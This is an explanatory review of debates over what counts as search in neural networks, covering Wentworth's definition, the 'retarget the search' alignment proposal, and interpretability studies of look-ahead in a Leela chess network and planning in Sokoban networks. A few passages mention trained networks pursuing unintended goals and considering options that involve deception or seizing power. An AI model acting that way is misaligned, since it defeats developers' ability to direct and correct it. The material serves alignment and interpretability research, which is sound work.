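On the grid with the wall at c1, eleven squares are open, so a table of routes needs only 110 entries, one for each pair of start and goal. That table gives a correct route to any destination on the map. If the walls can be anywhere, there are 132 possible pairs of start and goal, and each of the other ten squares can be open or blocked, which makes 132 × 2¹⁰ = 135,168 entries. On a ten-by-ten grid, the number is 9,900 × 2⁹⁸, or about 3 × 10³³. The A* program is the same length in all three cases. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*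 argues more generally that a table grows with its number of entries even under the most efficient encoding, so beyond some size it is longer than a program that computes the answers.

Wentworth's reply therefore works in practice if the range of problems is wide enough, but it fails in principle because an impossibly large lookup table would still take in a goal and return a plan, and the definition can exclude it only by its size. For a small map, a network could use a table of ordinary size, so finding that it can reach any destination on one map does not rule out a table.

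Gauss-Jordan elimination, which solves sets of linear equations without testing candidates, is a harder case. It is short and accepts infinitely many problems. If x − y = 4 becomes x − y = 6 while x + y stays at 10, the same method returns x = 8 and y = 2 instead of x = 7 and y = 3. Vendrov pointed out that Wentworth's description of search seems to include this method. Wentworth answered that he uses "search" and a narrow sense of "optimization" as near synonyms, since both take an objective and return something that scores well on it. He also counts gradient descent as search because it accepts a very broad class of objectives.

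This answer is consistent, but it doesn't exclude Gauss-Jordan elimination. The phrase "fairly broad range" could exclude it if solving linear equations counts as one kind of problem, no matter how many sets of equations there are. But Wentworth doesn't say how many kinds a process has to handle.

In a comment on Wentworth's post, Oliver Sourbut raised the similar case of fitting a line to data by inverting a matrix. Sourbut calls matrix inversion a powerful heuristic and reserves "search" for processes that weigh proposals. A person who uses it still deliberates when they recognize the type of problem, remember the method and judge that it will work. They might instead have judged that the problem had too many dimensions for the method to be practical. On this view, the search happens in choosing the method, while the broad definition would count the method itself as search if it worked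 on a wide enough range of problems.

### Search or planning?

Alex Turner asked Wentworth why he didn't call the process "general-purpose planning", since it takes in a goal and produces a plan. Turner worried that "search" would make readers think of algorithms like A* and Monte Carlo tree search. He was not fully satisfied with "planning" either, because it is also the name of a subfield of AI.

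Wentworth answered that he wants readers to think of those algorithms, because they don't work by babble and prune either. He added that people invented methods like A* by thinking about how a human would solve the problem better. Turner then felt confused again about what the post was arguing.

Turner has the better case here. Wentworth is right that A* doesn't try out complete routes at random, but it does compare partial ones, so the word "search" suggests a comparison of alternatives that his definition doesn't require. Whether humans count as doing search can also depend on what the word means. Vendrov and Wentworth agree on most of the facts about how people think, but Vendrov thinks humans are not very search-like, because they evaluate few possibilities directly, whereas Wentworth treats them as the main example of general-purpose search.

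### Do subproblems still need candidates?

Leon Lang accepted much of Wentworth's account but asked how the planner solves each subproblem. A computer that lists the stores open on Thursday evening may have to check every store in a database, even though it seems to avoid trial and error. Lang suspected that any solution the planner doesn't already have in memory requires some babbling. He added that chess players often seem to consider possible moves and look further into the best ones, and he recalled an interview in which the world champion Magnus Carlsen described searching quite exhaustively in some positions.

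Wentworth replied that trying candidates is fine once the problem is small. The number of candidates grows quickly with the size of the problem. If a plan involves ten choices with ten options each, there are 10¹⁰ complete plans, but a planner who can settle the choices one at a time has to check only 10 × 10 = 100 options. Most of the work is then finding a way to split the problem so that the planner rarely has to undo early choices.

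The reply is a good explanation of why people can plan without considering billions of plans. Even on this account, Lang's point holds, because the hundred options are candidates and something has to reject ninety of them. A system could therefore meet the broad definition as a whole while its work on each subproblem meets the narrow one. A researcher searching such a network for candidates should look for stores and time slots, and might find no complete plan until the end.

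The reply doesn't address Lang's other doubt, that "relax the problem" is unclear because it doesn't specify which constraints to ignore. On the grid, it makes sense to ignore the wall and keep the rule that the robot moves one square at a time. Ignoring that rule instead would let the robot jump anywhere, making the estimate useless. A person made that choice in the grid example, but a network would have to learn to make it.

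### Replacing the goal inside an AI

Wentworth wrote about general-purpose search because of a misunderstanding about a proposal for aligning AI, that is, making it pursue what its developers intend. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), which Wentworth had published shortly before, proposes to "retarget the search". It assumes researchers have very good tools for reading a network's internal activity. They would use these tools to find the network's internal concept of the goal they want, such as doing what the user intends. They would then find the network's search process and set its goal to that concept.

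If this worked, it would solve inner alignment, the problem of making sure that a trained system pursues the goal its developers trained it for rather than one of its own. Developers would still have to solve outer alignment, the problem of choosing a goal that is safe to pursue. Wentworth says the method isn't robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous. Researchers might also need to reset the goal repeatedly during training, before a badly aimed search became capable enough to cause harm.

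Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that the systems we care about probably won't contain a search of this kind. Saying they will is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, and Shah found the arguments for it weak. Search is also inefficient compared with heuristics. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't consider 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might consider ten or a million, but then the quality of its plans would depend mostly on the process that proposed them. Replacing the goal used to rank them would not necessarily change what kinds of plans the system produces.

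Wentworth asked whether Shah was imagining only brute-force search, and mentioned A*. Shah replied that A* has the same problem, because its heuristic would need to change along with its goal.

Suppose the goal in the grid was always d1 during training. Instead of a distance formula, the network might then store each square's true distance to d1, including the detour around the wall: 5 for a1, 1 for d2 and so on. In a large maze, these numbers would be far better than the formula at keeping A* out of dead ends. But if the goal changes to a3 and the stored numbers stay the same, A* still heads for d1. It goes through all ten other open squares before it reaches a3, which is two steps from the start. With the distance formula, a3 was the third square it took, counting the start. A* still finds the right route in this tiny maze, but a network with a fixed number of steps could run out of steps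 first.

Wentworth's answer was that a system can use relaxation to work out its heuristic from the problem it is given, so it will produce a new heuristic when the goal changes, as the distance formula does. This shows that a system can use heuristics and still plan for new goals, but it doesn't show that training will produce heuristics that adapt. Shah thought that if a network only ever has one goal, gradient descent would strongly favor building in heuristics specific to that goal.

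Another commenter made the same objection with Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with heuristics specialised for winning. If its goal were instead to maximise the most pawns it has at any point in the game, those heuristics would not help, and its tables of solved endgames would need recalculating. That goal is trivial, since players start with eight pawns and can't gain any, but keeping as many pawns as possible would make the same point. The commenter expected specialised methods to have such a large advantage on most tasks that a general one could not compete. Someone else replied that AI capable enough to be a serious risk would have to generalise well, and that a retargeted system could be less efficient and still good enough.

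### What the proposal needs beyond the definition

Shah and Wentworth made progress once they specified the system they meant. Shah distinguished an AI that is itself one big A* search with a single permanent goal from an AI that formulates subgoals and passes them to an A* subroutine. Wentworth had something like the subroutine in mind, which would either generate its own heuristics or draw them from a general-purpose library. Shah then asked what would happen to the part of the AI that chooses the goals.

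Wentworth replied that researchers would change only the "outermost call". When the robot has to fetch the key, the outermost call has the goal of getting into d1, and it makes another call with the goal of reaching b3. To send the robot somewhere else, researchers would replace the first goal and leave the process to generate the subgoals. If they overwrote the goal in every call, the robot would never fetch a key again. Shah accepted this as a plausible design and saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail on it, though he still expected real systems to be more tuned to their training and to rely less on search.

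So the proposal requires much more than the broad definition does. The network has to store its overall goal where researchers can find and change it. It needs a concept that matches the goal they want, in a form the search can accept. Its heuristics must suit the new goal or adapt to it, and the search has to control what the system does. A system could lack any of these and still turn goals into plans. NicholasKees and janus think general-purpose search would probably keep its target separate from the rest of its machinery, but they add that nobody knows what form a target takes in a search that a network has learned.

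Benito shows the difference between giving a system a task and replacing its goal. An employer can ask him to ship books or find housing, and he will make a plan. That meets the broad definition, but it doesn't change why he does what the employer asks. Shah doubted that anyone could retarget an adult human, even with full access to the brain. Wentworth thought it would basically work, but that someone with a single goal wired in would pursue it relentlessly, quite unlike most people, who act largely out of habit and, if pressed, aren't sure what goal to give their own search. A language model that plans whatever its user requests likewise accepts many goals as input, but researchers would have to look inside it to learn whether it has an overall goal that they could replace.

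One commenter suggested a less demanding use of the same tools. If researchers could read the goal of a network's search but not replace it, they could retrain the network with different settings until it acquired a goal they wanted. The network would still need an explicit internal goal, but its heuristics could be specialised to any degree, because each retrained network would learn its own.

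## The view that no single definition of search is useful

Some researchers doubt that a better definition would help. NicholasKees and janus observe that almost everyone counts A* and Monte Carlo tree search as search, but people disagree about evolution and gradient descent. They take this disagreement as evidence that the concept is confusing. Rubi Hudson, who is more pessimistic, tried in *Searching for Searching for Search* to write a definition that covers everything people reasonably call search, but found it too broad to use.

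### From heuristics to search

Hudson treats Demski's selection and control as two ends of a continuum, because a search program that generates only some of the options and scores them imperfectly also depends on heuristics. The two are even harder to separate inside a network. A forward pass has a fixed number of steps, so it can only approximate a search of unlimited length. Hudson thinks it would do this with a series of heuristics, which would make search one way of arranging heuristics.

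*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, a speculative post from October 2024, takes this view to its limit by proposing that networks contain nothing but heuristics. It defines a heuristic as a simple, local function that a network learned in training, such as a bit of arithmetic or a lookup. But A* also consists of additions, comparisons and lookups, and it searches by comparing routes. A network made entirely of heuristics could therefore still search, depending on how they are combined.

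Networks seem to differ in how they solve problems. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess network, reviews work that identified search in a network trained on an artificial task and planning in networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban. It contrasts these results with Nikankin and colleagues' finding that networks can do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics and no general method.

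### Where the bits come from

Picking the one right answer from 2ᴺ candidates takes N bits of selection, but often more than one candidate will do. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes a measure by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that allows for this:

bits = −log₂(number of outcomes at least as good ÷ number of all outcomes).

Reaching the second-best of eight outcomes therefore takes −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits.

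NicholasKees and janus suggest asking where a process gets its bits of information. Comparing candidates is only one source, as the eight queens puzzle shows. The task is to place eight queens on a chessboard so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. There are about 4.4 billion ways to place the queens, and 92 of them are solutions.

| Arrangements the solver allows | Number | Bits still needed |
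|---|---|---|
| Any eight squares | 4,426,165,368 | 25.5 |
| One queen in each column | 16,777,216 | 17.5 |
| One queen in each column and each row | 40,320 | 8.8 |

An eight-queens solver that describes the board as a list of eight different row numbers, one for each column, can't express arrangements that break the row and column rules. This supplies 16.7 of the 25.5 bits needed to find a solution before the solver has compared anything. It could get the other 8.8 by trying lists at random and checking the diagonals. About one list in 438 works, compared with one in 48 million for eight squares picked at random.

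Mathematicians also know a recipe for placing the queens that needs no comparison. On a twelve-by-twelve board, the queens' rows, taken column by column, are the even numbers from 2 to 12 followed by the odd numbers from 1 to 11. On the ordinary eight-by-eight board, the odd numbers need reordering, which gives 2, 4, 6, 8, 3, 1, 7, 5. A program that prints this list achieves the full 25.5 bits without searching, because whoever found the recipe had already worked out where the queens go. Training could similarly find a recipe that a network then uses without searching.

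The number of bits measures how rare a result is, and it can be the same whether the result came from a long search or no search. The number also depends on how the puzzle is first described. Someone who describes it as choosing among the 40,320 lists would credit the random solver with only 8.8 bits.

### Why an experimenter might miss the candidates

A better description reduces the computation a search needs, but it also changes what a researcher would find inside the system. A common program for the queens puzzle fills one column at a time and backtracks when it gets stuck. To check a square, it only needs a record of which rows and diagonals already have a queen. The board has 8 rows and 15 diagonals in each direction, so 38 on/off flags are enough. Almost none of these flags represents a queen on a particular square. If a network used a similar scheme, a researcher looking for pictures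 of the board could easily miss it.

Human chess players also use compressed descriptions. NicholasKees and janus cite research showing that masters remember positions from real games better than novices do, because they store familiar groups of pieces as units. The advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. No scheme can shorten every description without losing information. For example, there are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, including the empty one, so at least one of the eight can't have its own shorter code. The masters' units shorten descriptions of positions that occur in play but don't help with most others.

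Many chess concepts also leave out details of the position. In a pin, a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it, and this can happen almost anywhere on the board. A network that evaluated "pin the knight" as an option would be evaluating many positions at once, so a probe for one future position could miss this evaluation.

The candidates may also be parts of the problem instead of solutions to it. NicholasKees and janus note that transformers seem to form a draft answer in early layers and refine it in later ones. They suggest that a network might use the draft to find a constraint it breaks, then use that constraint to improve it. One method for the queens puzzle works much like this. It starts with a queen in every column, picks the one with the most conflicts and moves it to the square in its column with the fewest. The method compares squares within a column,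 never complete boards. It easily solves the puzzle with a million queens, though it can get stuck and have to start again.

NicholasKees and janus recommend tools that measure many things at once, rather than experiments that give a yes-or-no answer, because researchers may not know what form the candidates take. Such tools might reveal a form nobody had thought to test for, but researchers would still have to decide whether it was search.

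### Three ways to find a square root

Hudson compares three procedures that people call search. Each of them can find the square root of 2, which is about 1.414.

To find the square root of 2, trial and elimination generates some numbers at random, squares them, keeps those whose squares are closest to 2 and generates more numbers near them. Gradient descent adjusts a single number. It can use the error (x² − 2)², whose slope is 4x(x² − 2), and subtract a small multiple of the slope from x. If the multiple is 0.05, a first guess of 1 becomes 1.2, then about 1.33, then about 1.39. Binary search starts with every number between 1 and 2 and gets one bit from each test, which is whether the midpoint is too large or too small. The first midpoint, 1.5, has a square of 2.25, so binary search discards everything above 1.5. The next midpoint, 1.25, is too small, so it discards everything below that.

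The three procedures have little in common beyond their result. They start with several options, one option and all the options, and they update them in different ways. Hudson therefore lists the substeps that a search might use:

- generating new options, or eliminating old ones
- evaluating options by giving them scores, or comparing them without scores
- modifying an option
- merging several options into fewer, or splitting them into more
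- rearranging the options into different groups
- "thinking", which means keeping the same options but looking at the input differently
- selecting some options to continue with, or the final answer

A maze solver's options could be actions, places where it might end up, or narrow passages that every route must use. It might search through all of these together, and then its options would not be comparable with one another.

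Hudson defines search roughly as a process that generates sets of possible actions, outcomes or intermediate points, repeatedly uses them to produce new sets, and ends by choosing one action. Hudson thinks this definition includes everything one could reasonably call search, but that it is "useless". It is so broad that an image classifier whose layers gradually narrow its estimates from many labels to one arguably fits, if naming a label counts as an action.

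### Too narrow or too broad

Researchers who look for a particular procedure, such as a tree of chess moves with a score for each, can say what they expect to find. But a network might search in a way that no human programmer would think of, and they would miss it. If they broaden the definition to include such cases, they no longer know what to look for.

The problem is worse for researchers trying to show that a network does not search. Hudson thinks such a result would be valuable, because a network without search would probably generalise less well and so be less likely to deceive people. But failing to find one kind of search doesn't rule out the others, and the broad definition doesn't list the kinds they would need to rule out.

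Dovetail, a research group trying to define optimization formally, says on its page *Defining optimization* that a formal definition could determine which systems optimize without giving anyone a practical way to check. The group therefore also wants methods that rely on approximations or on assumptions about the system.

Hudson suggests looking for single substeps of search, such as "evaluating" and "eliminating", which have much tighter definitions than "search" itself. A researcher who has found one substep could use it to locate the others. Tracking them through training might show when a network begins to search. Finding the options a network is considering would also be useful by itself, since some might involve deception or seizing power. However, Hudson had drafted most of the essay in 2022, and by 2024 regarded this approach only as a way to reduce the difficulties.

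Hudson says that finding a substep would be strong evidence of search. This seems to overstate the evidence if the substep appears alone, because systems eliminate and score things for many reasons. An image classifier, for example, scores every label. The evidence would be much stronger if a researcher showed that several substeps feed into one another and that the scores determine which options are kept.

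### Judging optimization from outside

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) avoids these problems by defining optimization through outward behaviour. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states to a small set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. A ball in a valley qualifies because it still rolls to the bottom after a push, but billiard balls on a table do not, because moving one changes where they all come to rest.

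Flint's definition also allows for degrees. A barrier could stop the ball halfway down the valley, but a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over. The valley, ball and robot together can therefore cope with more kinds of disturbance than the valley and ball alone.

One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent. If someone changes the program's current guess while it is running, the program corrects it. With the numbers used above, changing the guess to 1.6 leads to about 1.42 after one step. Changing it to −1, however, would send the program to the negative root. Binary search recovers from fewer changes. If someone replaces its current range with 1.6 to 1.8, which doesn't contain the answer, it can only close in on 1.6. Both programs are standard examples of search, but gradient descent is much more robust in Flint's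 sense.

The definition applies to whole systems, and Flint doubts that one can generally identify the part that does the optimizing. A person trying to make money would fail without a liver, but Flint thinks asking whether the liver is an optimizer makes no more sense than asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. This is awkward for research on networks, where people want to know precisely which part does the optimizing.

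NicholasKees and janus use an image classifier to show a problem with applying the definition to a network's internal computation. A classifier can map thousands of different photographs of cats, many of them blurred or badly lit, to the label "cat". This looks like movement from a wide range of states to a small target despite disturbances, but it doesn't seem to be the kind of optimization that people worry about when they discuss mesa-optimizers. Flint also says that a feed-forward network that identifies faces is not an optimizing system.

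Robustness to interference is a poor guide to whether a network searched. A stronger disturbance would exclude the classifier. If a researcher replaces its activity halfway through with activity from a photograph of a dog, it will answer "dog" and will not return to "cat". But a network that searched in its early layers and only passed on the result in its later ones could fail the same test.

### What a partial definition can still test

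A researcher can run a good experiment without defining search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero without the engine's tree search. Jenner told Daniel Filan in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024) that the team would ideally have found a search tree. They settled for testing for look-ahead, a broader property, which means that the network represents moves it is likely to make later and uses them to choose its present move. Jenner called this a rough definition and said they chose it mainly because they could show that the network met it.

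It still gave Jenner and colleagues a prediction that could have failed. Leela's network has separate activations for each square of the board. If it looks ahead, the activations for the square where it will move after the opponent's reply should contain information it needs to choose its current move. They replaced the activations for that square with those from a slightly altered position. In one layer, the average effect was equivalent to reducing the probability of the best move from 50% to 13%. Excluding the square that differed in the altered position and the square where the immediate move lands, the most sensitive other square had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

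In a post with the same title as the paper, Jenner explains why this is not yet evidence of search. The network might follow a single promising line of play and, if that line turns out badly, use a heuristic to switch to a safe move without comparing it to anything. The experiment also can't show whether the network spots a future checkmate and prepares for it, or goes through its present moves and considers what could follow each.

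Finding search in a network also might not reveal a goal. Jenner suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines of play, but points out that it could do so using heuristics specific to chess, without explicitly representing winning. Hudson worries more generally that if most ways a network could search don't involve a consistent objective, researchers could find the search and still not learn what the network will pursue.

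A network's preference can be missing from the part that evaluates its options, as in a network trained to play Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that this network starts pieces of a path at the boxes and the targets, extends them, prunes those that run into obstacles, and lets the path with the strongest activity suppress the others. The strength of that activity works rather like a score, but they found that it doesn't reflect path length, even though training deducted 0.1 points for each step. The network still generally takes the shorter path, because paths grow only a few squares at a time and the shorter one usually connects first. A researcher who had found only the scores would wrongly conclude that the network has no preference for short paths.

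## Do chess and Sokoban networks generate and evaluate candidates?

Researchers have looked most closely for candidates in networks that play chess and Sokoban. Good play in both games depends on what will happen several moves later, and a researcher who knows the best continuation can look for those future moves inside the network.

### Future moves in a chess network

Jenner and colleagues wanted chess positions that a network could not easily solve with heuristics. They took 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess, each with a single winning move and a known best continuation. They discarded the puzzles that a smaller, weaker version of Leela's network could solve. They also discarded those that the full network got wrong, since there was no reason to expect it to represent the right continuation. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

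In one of the positions, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. When they replaced the activity on single squares with activity from slightly altered positions, the third move's target square, here h4, proved especially important. They used only alterations that had a large effect on the full network's preferred move and little effect on the weak network, so a simple rule that both networks had learned is unlikely to explain the result.

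They measured the effects in log odds,

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability that the network gives to the right move. On this scale, the average effect for the third move's target square was a drop of 1.88.

A transformer moves information between squares with components called attention heads. Each head in Leela's network has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, which control how much information each square takes from every square. One of the 360 heads often carries information from the third move's target square back to the first move's (from h4 to g6 in the example). Setting the weight that links these two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero all at once had a much smaller effect.

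Other heads follow the movement of a particular piece. A rook head, for example, connects squares that a rook could travel between. Jenner and colleagues blocked these heads from moving information from the third move's target square to any square except the one the piece would come from. The network could still consider moving a rook to h4, but it would have trouble computing what the rook would attack from there. In 60% of the puzzles that continue beyond the third move, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other kinds of piece had little effect.

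A probe also predicted the destination square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. Jenner told Filan that the interventions are the more robust evidence, but that connecting them to look-ahead takes some argument. Together, the interventions and the probe are strong evidence that the network looks ahead in many of these puzzles.

Some puzzles show no effect, even after the filtering. Jenner thought the team could explain the ones it had checked, but accepted that readers might not be convinced. The filtering also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent replies on the square where the first move landed, compared with 47% of the original set. The effects are weaker in puzzles where the opponent replies on a different square.

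The square of the opponent's reply also matters less than one might expect, since a program that searched a tree of moves would normally have to work out the reply before judging the third move. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be obvious in most of these puzzles, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse.

### One line of play or several

A network that follows a single line of play could produce all of these results. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search.

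Jenner described an informal, unpublished test to Filan. In a few puzzles, two different first moves led to checkmate. When the team interfered with one of them, the network still estimated that it was winning. When they interfered with both, the estimate fell by more than the sum of the two separate effects. A network that takes the better of two options would behave this way. But the test covered only a handful of positions, and it measured the network's estimate of who was winning, which is a separate output from its choice of move.

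*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examines whether the network looks further ahead and considers alternative moves. The fifth move (the player's third) affects the network's present choice in most types of puzzle, though the size of the effect depends heavily on which moves land on the same square. A probe for the seventh move performs poorly, but better than one on a random network. The head that carries information back from the third move's square also seems to carry it back from the fifth's, so the network may use the same mechanism at different distances.

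Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two roughly equal lines of play, where the network gives the first move of each line a probability of about one half. Disturbing the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other line. The network therefore seems to represent where both lines lead.

This is close to what the narrow definition predicts, but the change in preference has a simple explanation. The network gives each move a score, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With only two moves, A and B, the formula is

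p(A) = e^A / (e^A + e^B),

where the exponents are the two scores. If both moves score 2, each gets 50%. If the score of B falls to 1, A rises to 73%, even though nothing about A has changed. Cruz's result shows that the future of each line affects the score of its own first move. It doesn't show that the network compares the lines before the final formula, which programmers wrote.

Still, scoring a move by following its consequences would be a large part of search. The network would have learned to generate and assess continuations, and the built-in formula would make only the final choice. But Cruz can't rule out sophisticated pattern matching, in which the network recognises a promising arrangement of pieces without working through the moves.

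In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found further signs that a newer Leela network scores moves in parallel. They approximated its layers with simpler components, then traced which components affected each move. The chains of components behind different candidate moves ran largely side by side. This fits the network's design, in which a move's score depends only on the final activity at the two squares the piece moves from and to.

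In one position Lin and colleagues studied, White could give checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move only 28.8%, behind a pawn capture on g7 at 35.8% and just ahead of another queen capture at 26.1%. The components behind the checkmate move responded to the white bishop that makes it possible and to a black rook's defence. The researchers attribute the move's low percentage to other parts of the computation that gave too much weight to defensive considerations around the pawn on g2, which favoured a more cautious move.

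### Right in the middle, wrong at the end

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek found thousands of comparable mistakes in the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. To find the top-ranked move after each layer, they left out the contributions of all later layers and passed the result to the usual output stage. In many puzzles, the winning move ranks first at a middle layer but not in the final output. They call these forgotten puzzles.

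They collected 8,648 such puzzles, using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues except for the requirement that the network get the answer right. To check that the network understood the rest of the solution, they required it to give more than 50% probability to each later correct move once the right first move had been played. Most of the forgotten moves are checks or captures, and 87.3% of the puzzles involve a sacrifice. In 68.3% of cases, the network plays a quiet move instead.

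The look-ahead still works in these positions. The third move's target square has an unusually large effect, and setting the single attention weight to zero lowers the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe finds the third move's target with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solves. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the network still prefers the right move just before the last calculation in its last layer.

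Leela's network also has a value head, the output that estimates who is winning. Sandmann and colleagues gave the network the position after the right move and the position after the move it had chosen. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head rated the position after the right move higher.

The two evaluations behind this figure came from two extra forward passes on positions that the researchers supplied, so they don't show that the network weighs these moves against each other when it chooses. If anything, they suggest that it doesn't do so reliably, because a program that compared only these two moves using the network's own value head would have picked the right one almost every time.

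Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play overrides the look-ahead. They took measures of king safety and threats from an old version of the chess program Stockfish, and calculated how each layer's preferences would change them on average:

Δc = Σ π(m) × [c(position after m) − c(present position)].

Here c is one of the measures, π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m, and the sum covers all legal moves. The later layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. The researchers then shifted the network's activity to put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, which recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

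With the same change, the network solved 519 more puzzles from a general set of 10,000, but failed 129 it had solved before. It also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so those answers could not have been forgotten ones restored. Winning moves in puzzles are so often sacrifices or attacks that a bolder network will do better on them, and some of the 71.7% may therefore come from boldness alone. The result is good evidence that caution contributes to the mistakes, but weaker evidence that every recovered answer came from the look-ahead.

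Leela's network learns to match the moves that the engine's tree search visits most. When the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the right move an average of 93.1% of its visits, so the training objective did not favor caution in these positions. The researchers think caution is a sensible habit in ordinary games that the network carries over to unusual positions where caution is a mistake.

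The network may look ahead successfully, with a heuristic then overruling the result. Or look-ahead and caution may both contribute to a single score for each move, in which case an evaluation does decide the output, but not a very good one. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a researcher who had found only the look-ahead would have predicted the wrong move in these positions.

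### Plans in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network that learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in model of what its moves would do. The network runs its three layers three times before each move and solves more levels when given extra time before its first move.

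Bush and colleagues say a network is planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. This is close to the narrow definition of search.

To look for plans, researchers trained a probe to predict, for each square, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes appear gradually, some growing forwards from the boxes and others backwards from the targets.

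They then built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. Using the directions their probes had learned, they marked squares on the short route as never to be used and pointed the first step towards the long route. Depending on the layer, this made the network walk the long way in 90.1% to 98.8% of levels, and push a box the long way in 56.2% to 80.6%. Random changes of similar size succeeded in at most 33.7%. For chess, Jenner told Filan that his team could make Leela miss its best move, but had not used a probe to make it play a particular alternative.

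The evidence for evaluation is weaker. Bush and colleagues show examples in which the network seems to start a route, detect that it is blocked and replace it with a longer one, or change which box it plans to push to which target. They call this evidence qualitative. The experiment with two routes adds little because the researchers suppressed the short route at every step, so even a network that was good at comparing routes would have struggled to return to it. In slides for the paper, they nonetheless call the process a "search-based planning procedure".

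### How the paths grow and compete

*Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of this process from the weights of a separately trained network of the same design. The network's memory has 96 channels, each a grid with one number for every square of the board. The paper calls 59 of these path channels. A high number in a "box right" channel, for example, means the network plans to push a box right from that square. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover steps up to about 50 ahead, so the network can plan to use the same square twice, in different directions.

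The network applies the same small sets of weights at every square, to the numbers on that square and its neighbours. Some of these weights copy "right" to the next square on the right, which extends a path forwards from a box. Others extend a path backwards from a target. Suppose a box on square 1 of a corridor has to reach square 7, which takes one push from each of squares 1 to 6. The forward path can fill in squares 1, 2 and 3 while the backward path fills in 6, 5 and 4, so the two meet in half the time one path would take alone. The weights that let a path turn a corner are weaker, so paths tend to run straight until something stops them.

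A path that runs into a wall picks up a negative number there. The weights that extend paths also carry this number back along the path, which weakens the path and lets another route emerge from an earlier junction. In one level, Taufeeque and colleagues forced the numbers at a wall to be positive, and the network planned a route straight through it. They repeated this test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, in which a path had suddenly weakened next to a negative number. Making the number positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. They think the second figure is lower because negative numbers in short-term channels also have other uses.

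The short-term channels for different directions also suppress each other. If "down" and "right" are both active on a box's square, eventually only the stronger one stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, one going down first and the other going right first, both routes appear at the start, but "down" soon suppresses "right" because its weights reinforce it slightly more. When the researchers deleted the weights that let the two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

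One test of whether the plan is stored in the path channels was to erase what those channels had retained from earlier steps, leaving only what the network could compute from its previous view of the board. Doing this to all 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels, to match the size of the other group, lowered it by 41.3%. So most of the plan is in the path channels. This doesn't show that the network compares plans, since erasing the plan would do similar damage if the network had stored only one.

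The mechanism also explains why the network fails on large boards. It trained only on 10 by 10 boards, including the outer walls. It can solve a 20 by 20 level that requires it to abandon a wrong path, but it fails on the 30 by 30 and 40 by 40 versions because the activity fades as a path gets longer. In a simplified example where each square passes on 90% of its activity, 35% remains after 10 squares and 4% after 30.

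Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update and maintain the network's memory by 1.2, and the network then solved the 40 by 40 level. (The usual output stage only fits the original board size, so they used a small probe to read off the moves.) In the illustration, each square would now pass on 108%, so the path would no longer fade. Larger increases were less reliable. With a factor of 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop and the network could not discard it.

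This is impressive evidence that the researchers understand how paths grow. But another 21 channels have no clear role, and moving an obstacle or the player by one square sometimes changes the network's route for no obvious reason. The researchers found similar path channels and weights in four more networks they trained from different random starts.

The network also learned part of this mechanism, the competition between directions, within the first 19 million of its 2 billion training steps. Hubinger and colleagues had suggested that gradient descent might have trouble finding search, because a partly formed search routine may be useless.

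### Are the paths candidates, and does anything score them?

In the level with two equally good routes, the network represents both and then drops one, which meets the narrow definition's requirement that an option be considered and rejected. The paths are often incomplete and grow in parallel, but the definition allows both. A* also scores partial routes, and a system can compare options without processing them one at a time.

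However, the options are smaller than complete solutions. The network handles each box separately and has no single representation of a future board, so it doesn't seem to compare complete solutions to the level. Each layer also keeps its own version of the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues found competition between directions on a square, and the network selects a whole route through these local competitions.

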